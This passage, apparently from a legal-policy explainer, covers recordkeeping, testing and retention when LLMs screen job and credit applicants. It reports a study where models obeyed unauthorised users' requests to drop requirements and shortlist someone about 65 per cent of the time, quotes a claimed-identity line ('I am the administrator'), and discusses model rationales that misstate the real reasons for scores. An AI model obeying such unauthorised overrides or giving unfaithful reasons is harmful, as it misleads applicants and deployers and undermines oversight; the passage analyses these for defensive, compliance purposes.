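Credit law takes a similar approach. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12*, the official interpretation of Regulation B's record-keeping rules, lets a lender keep only selected items from an application if it enters them into a computer system and decides mechanically on those items alone. A lender that gives an LLM the whole application doesn't qualify, so it has to keep all of it.

If the model compares applicants, the record should also include the other résumés and the order in which the model saw them. Two of the four models that Roy and colleagues tested were more likely to pick the weaker of two résumés when the stronger one came first.

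The instructions include anything a user typed during the screening. When an unauthorised user asked them to drop a requirement and shortlist someone, the models complied about 65 per cent of the time if the prompt didn't restrict such requests, and 1 per cent of the time with the best controls. The record should therefore show who sent each instruction and what that person was entitled to change. Because anyone can type "I am the administrator", the sender's identity should come from the login system.

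Exceptions need their own field because a waived requirement can otherwise look like a met one. Suppose an HR manager lets an applicant through without a forklift certificate because the applicant has booked the course. Recording the certificate as "met" would later suggest that the firm had seen one. With an entry such as "not met, waived by the HR manager on 3 March, course booked for April", anyone comparing this applicant with a rejected one can see why the results differ. Roy and colleagues recommend keeping the evidence, the assessments, the authorised changes and the decision separate for this reason, although they note that nobody has yet tested whether such records help reviewers to catch errors.

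The cut-off means little unless the record also names the model version. The same researchers found that the score that best separated each model's own "shortlist" and "reject" answers was 53 for one model and 73 for two others. An applicant who scored 60 would be 7 points above the cut-off on the first model and 13 points below it on the others.

### What a stored rationale proves

If the firm had kept only the rationale, it could not prove what had lowered the score, even if a tamper-proof timestamp showed when the model wrote the rationale and that nobody had edited it since.

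Reasons a model writes later, on request, are weaker still. Suppose the applicant complains in September and the firm asks the model why it rejected her. The model works from whatever file and prompt the firm now supplies, and the prompt will normally mention that she was rejected. The firm may also have changed models since March. By September the firm knows what she is alleging, so whoever writes the prompt can steer the answer without meaning to. The March rationale at least predates the dispute. In an American court, a new reason that differs from the old one can also count against the employer.

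A lender that uses an LLM to write its letters should also store the text it sends. The CFPB lets lenders discard paper copies of notices if their computers can regenerate the relevant information. A template filled from stored data will reproduce the same letter every time, but an LLM may write a different one.

A test run after the decision is better evidence than a rationale produced after it, but the test's reliability depends on how accurately the firm has kept the input, the instructions and the model. Those fields are therefore more useful in a dispute than the rationale.

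### Testing rationales on a sample

Before a deployer uses model rationales in its notices, it should find out how often they are unfaithful. It can draw a random sample of recent rejections, run a counterfactual test on each, and count the rationales that fail.

Suppose the deployer tests 300 rejections and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* randomly chosen cases is

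(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

The upper 95 per cent bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 cases, that is 0.0099, or about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer. Finding a few failures raises the bound:

| Failures in 300 cases | Observed rate | Upper 95% bound |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
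| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |

If a lender sends 10,000 denial letters a year and 1 per cent give a false or incomplete reason, that is 100 letters a year.

The bound covers only the failures that the tests can detect. If the tests catch only half the omissions, because the deployer didn't think to test tone or postcode, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with a true rate of about 2 per cent. The bound can be much higher for a small group. If 30 of the 300 applicants wrote in a second language, the bound for that group is 9.5 per cent. A deployer that expects trouble with a particular group should therefore sample it separately.

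Testing 300 files in four versions, with 20 runs of each version, takes 24,000 runs. Roy and colleagues made 16,800 runs to test four models on 210 résumés, so a large employer or a vendor could realistically afford a test of this size, but a firm that hires ten people a year probably could not. A small firm would do better to leave model rationales out of its letters.

A particular rationale can still be false even if the model passes the test. Regulation B requires each notice to be accurate, so a lender can't answer a complaint about one false letter by saying that 99 per cent of its letters are correct. Averages also don't rule out odd results in single cases. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall link between surnames and scores, yet after they removed two qualifications from an IT résumé, one model scored it 55 under one surname and 78 under another. The gap may have been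 noise, but an applicant who got the 55 would still want an explanation. A clean sample shows that the rationales are good enough to use as drafts, but the deployer still has to check each draft against test results or recorded points before sending it.

### When to test again and when to stop

The deployer should draw a new sample whenever the model, prompt or cut-off changes. Roy and colleagues add two more triggers, which are changes to the form of the answer and to users' permissions. After any of these changes, the deployer should leave rationales out of its notices until the new sample passes.

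The rationales also need regular checks in case the provider changes something without saying so. Suppose a lender tests 100 denials a month and withdraws rationales from its notices if three or more fail. If the true failure rate stays at 1 per cent, the test will raise a false alarm in about 8 per cent of months. If the rate rises to 5 per cent, the test has an 88 per cent chance of detecting the rise in the first month. A threshold of one failure would detect more rises but would also raise a false alarm in most months at the 1 per cent rate.

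The lender should set the threshold before it sees any results, because otherwise it will be tempted to explain away the third failure. Some failures should count for more than others. If a single test shows that religion changed a decision and the rationale cited debt, the lender has to address the decision itself and could not defend waiting for two more such cases.

### Reruns and retired models

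Roy and colleagues ran every résumé 20 times, even at temperature 0, because the answers still varied. Repeated reruns therefore give a range of scores, and the recorded score sometimes falls outside it. Suppose the record shows a score of 54 from March, but 20 reruns in September give scores from 61 to 65. Either the March score was a fluke or the model has changed since.

Control files can help show whether the model has changed or the original score was a chance result. The firm keeps 20 made-up résumés, records their average scores in March, and runs them again alongside the contested file in September. If the control scores have changed too, the model has probably changed, and the September reruns are weak evidence of how it behaved in March. If the control scores have stayed the same, the 54 was probably a chance result, and the applicant has a strong case for a fresh assessment. Recording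 the model's name isn't enough to rule out a change, since Simpson and colleagues found that one model's answers changed within a month under the same name.

Once a provider retires a hosted model, nobody outside the company can rerun it. Testing its successor shows only how the successor behaves. The deployer can reduce this risk in several ways:

- test adverse decisions when it makes them, or at least those most likely to lead to a complaint;
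- use the notice period before retirement to test every open dispute;
- choose a model whose weights it can download, and keep a copy with the software and settings it used.

The last option gives the most control, though different hardware or software can still change some results. If the deployer used none of these options, it can prove what score the applicant got and which rule it applied, but it can no longer find out why the score was low. It should admit this if asked.

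### What to require from vendors

A deployer that buys a screening tool depends on the vendor for much of this evidence. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the American bank supervisors issued jointly in April 2026, acknowledges that vendors may withhold a model's code, data or method. It still treats validation and continuing checks of the vendor's model as sound practice for the bank. The guidance excludes generative AI, but the advice applies at least as well to an LLM. A contract should give the deployer:

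- a fixed model version, with written notice before the vendor changes the model, its settings or its own instructions;
- enough notice of retirement to finish testing, and continued access for disputes already under way;
- the exact input, instructions and raw output for every decision, in a form it can export;
- permission to run edited files in bulk and to show the results to applicants, regulators and courts;
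- control over deletion, including the power to suspend it when a dispute begins.

Permission to test is especially important because a vendor's ordinary terms may limit automated use or forbid customers to publish test results. The deployer may discover this only after an applicant has asked for an explanation. A promise to pay the deployer's legal costs is a poor substitute for permission, because the deployer would still lack a reason to give the applicant.

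Small employers can rarely negotiate such terms. They can still ask for them before buying, and prefer a vendor that offers them as standard.

### How long to keep the record

The minimum periods vary widely:

| Law | Records | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, consumer credit | Application, information used to evaluate it, notice and reasons | 25 months after notifying the applicant |
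| Regulation B, business credit | The same | Usually 12 months, with different rules for larger businesses |
| Federal employment rules, private employers | Applications and other hiring records | 1 year from the record or the decision, whichever is later |
| Federal employment rules, state and local government | The same | 2 years |
| California employment rules | Applications, and data that automated decision systems use or produce | 4 years |
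| EU AI Act, providers and deployers | Automatic logs under their control | 6 months |
| EU AI Act, providers | Technical documentation | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into use |

Regulation B, which the CFPB publishes, sets how long lenders must keep credit records. Consumer Compliance Outlook, a Federal Reserve publication, lists adverse action notices and the records of lenders' fair-lending self-tests among the documents that a lender must keep. The regulation also covers recorded information that the lender used to evaluate the application. A rationale that a loan officer read before denying a loan probably counts as such information, even if it was false. California's rules are broad enough to cover an applicant's score and rationale too.

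These are minimums, and an applicant can sue after they expire. According to the Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011), Congress raised the time limit for civil suits under ECOA from two years to five. The 25-month retention period was a month longer than the old limit but is almost three years shorter than the new one. Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) mentions no change to the retention period in the 2026 amendments to Regulation B. A lender that deletes everything after 25 months may face a lawsuit in the fourth year with no record of its reasons.

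The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a hiring dispute. An applicant may learn only after that that the employer used a tool, and the log may be the only evidence of which version scored her. This duty starts in December 2027 for hiring and credit tools, and other laws can require a longer period.

The ordinary retention schedule no longer applies when a dispute starts. For example, once someone files a federal discrimination charge, the employer must keep all relevant records until the case ends.

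### Privacy and lawsuits

Privacy is a good reason to keep less. A complete record contains a person's whole application, sometimes including details of health, religion or family from the covering letter. The GDPR requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. A data breach would expose the data of rejected applicants, who got nothing in return for providing it.

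The best way to make the record smaller is to remove unnecessary data from the model's input. If the firm doesn't need an applicant's photograph, home address or date of birth for screening, it can remove them before giving the file to the model, and the record will still be accurate. If it removes them only from the stored copy, the record no longer matches the model's input, and a rerun may give a different score.

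The firm can also save space by storing one copy of the résumé with the scores and a line describing each edit, such as "last job extended by two years", instead of 80 copies. After the minimum period, it could reduce the record to the decision, the rule, the test results and the notice, if it can justify keeping those for the rest of the time in which the applicant could sue. It would need to run any other tests it might later want before deleting the full input.

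The other objection, from lawyers, is that anything in the record may end up in front of a jury, including a failed validation test or a rationale marked "not supported". A firm that knew its rationales were unreliable and kept sending them would look worse than one that had never checked.

Keeping poor records to avoid this is a bad strategy. The applicant's expert may be able to run the same tests, and a firm with poor records will have no answer. If an American litigant destroys electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, the court can tell the jury to assume it was unfavourable. Federal credit law protects some voluntary self-tests from disclosure if the lender corrects the problems it finds. The lender loses that protection if it voluntarily shares the results with an applicant, so it should take legal advice before deciding which tests to keep confidential and which to use in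 notices.

The firm could also stop asking for rationales that nobody uses. It would then have less personal data to protect and no false statements to explain in court. If its prompt asks for the reasons before the score, removing that request may change the scores, so the firm would need to validate the tool again.

### What standards and regulators ask for

Two draft standards deal with logging under the AI Act. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines traceability as being able to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning. This is meant to let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose, not to explain one applicant's score. The draft also ties log retention to harm. If the harm is irreversible, the logs must last until someone can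 identify it and trace it to its cause, which could take longer than six months.

The second draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), is the European version of an international standard. It describes logs that can hold inputs, outputs, decisions, users' overrides and written notes, so a deployer could store most of the completed record's fields in one. It also lists redress for users as a possible purpose of logging. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. CEN's listings give publication dates in mid-2027, only about six months before the duties begin.

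The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) comes closer to asking for a record of individual decisions. In its guidance on AI and data protection, the ICO tells organisations to record the decisions an AI system makes, whether the person asked for human intervention or contested the result, and whether the organisation changed the decision. In separate guidance on explaining AI decisions, written with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020, it uses the term "rationale explanation" for the reasons that led to a decision. A model's written justification for a score qualifies only if it gives the reasons that led to that score. Both documents predate the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which rewrote Britain's rules on automated decisions, so deployers should check for newer versions.

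The US model-risk guidance of April 2026 recommends validating a model before its first use, monitoring it afterwards and documenting exceptions. If a bank must use a model before validation is complete, the Federal Reserve suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. A lender could similarly keep rationales out of notices until the first sample passes. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. LLMs are outside the guidance's scope, and a footnote leaves the controls for such tools to each bank's own risk management.

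Examiners have newer material for LLMs, including a framework that the OCC (2026) issued in November. It lists documentation and auditability among its 16 components, and suggests classifying a system more by the consequences of its failure than by its technical sophistication. On that basis, a simple prompt used to refuse loans would need tighter controls than an advanced model used to draft internal memos. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, and *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group has published questions that examiners may ask about AI and documents they may request. A bank that can produce the prompt, model version and validation results for a past denial will be better able to answer than one that has only the model's rationales.

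### Wording for a partial explanation

Often a deployer can support part of an explanation. The logistics firm can tell the applicant her score, the cut-off and the measured effect of two changes, as in its letter under European law. But the model read the whole résumé, so the letter should end:

> Other parts of your résumé may also have affected the score, and we have not tested them.

That sentence is awkward for the firm, but leaving it out would suggest the list was complete. The firm shouldn't add the model's rationale as extra detail. If the applicant has already received that rationale, the letter should correct it: "We previously told you that the reason was a lack of supervisory experience. Our tests do not support that."

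If the firm hasn't tested anything, it has less to offer:

> An AI tool scored your résumé 54 out of 100, and we reject applications that score below 60. We do not know which parts of your résumé led to this score. You can ask for a recruiter to assess your application without seeing the score.

The final offer must be genuine. This letter would be lawful for most private employers in the United States, and it is more useful to the applicant than a false reason stated confidently.

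### When not to use the model

A lender can't send either letter as its statement of reasons under Regulation B, because "we do not know" is not a specific reason and an admittedly partial list may omit a principal one. If tests can't identify the principal reasons for a denial, the lender should not deny the loan on the model's output. It can have a loan officer assess the application from scratch without seeing the model's score, or use a scorecard. The same applies to a European deployer that makes fully automated decisions and can't explain the procedure it actually applied.

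A deployer should also keep the model out of such decisions if the vendor forbids testing or changes the model without notice, because the deployer could at any time lose the ability to explain a result. It should do the same if identical runs on the same file split almost evenly between approval and denial.

Sometimes the tests reveal a clear reason that the deployer doesn't want to put in writing. If the logistics firm would be embarrassed to tell an applicant that it denied her an interview because of an employment gap, it should stop showing the model employment dates, check that the gap no longer affects the scores, and screen her again.
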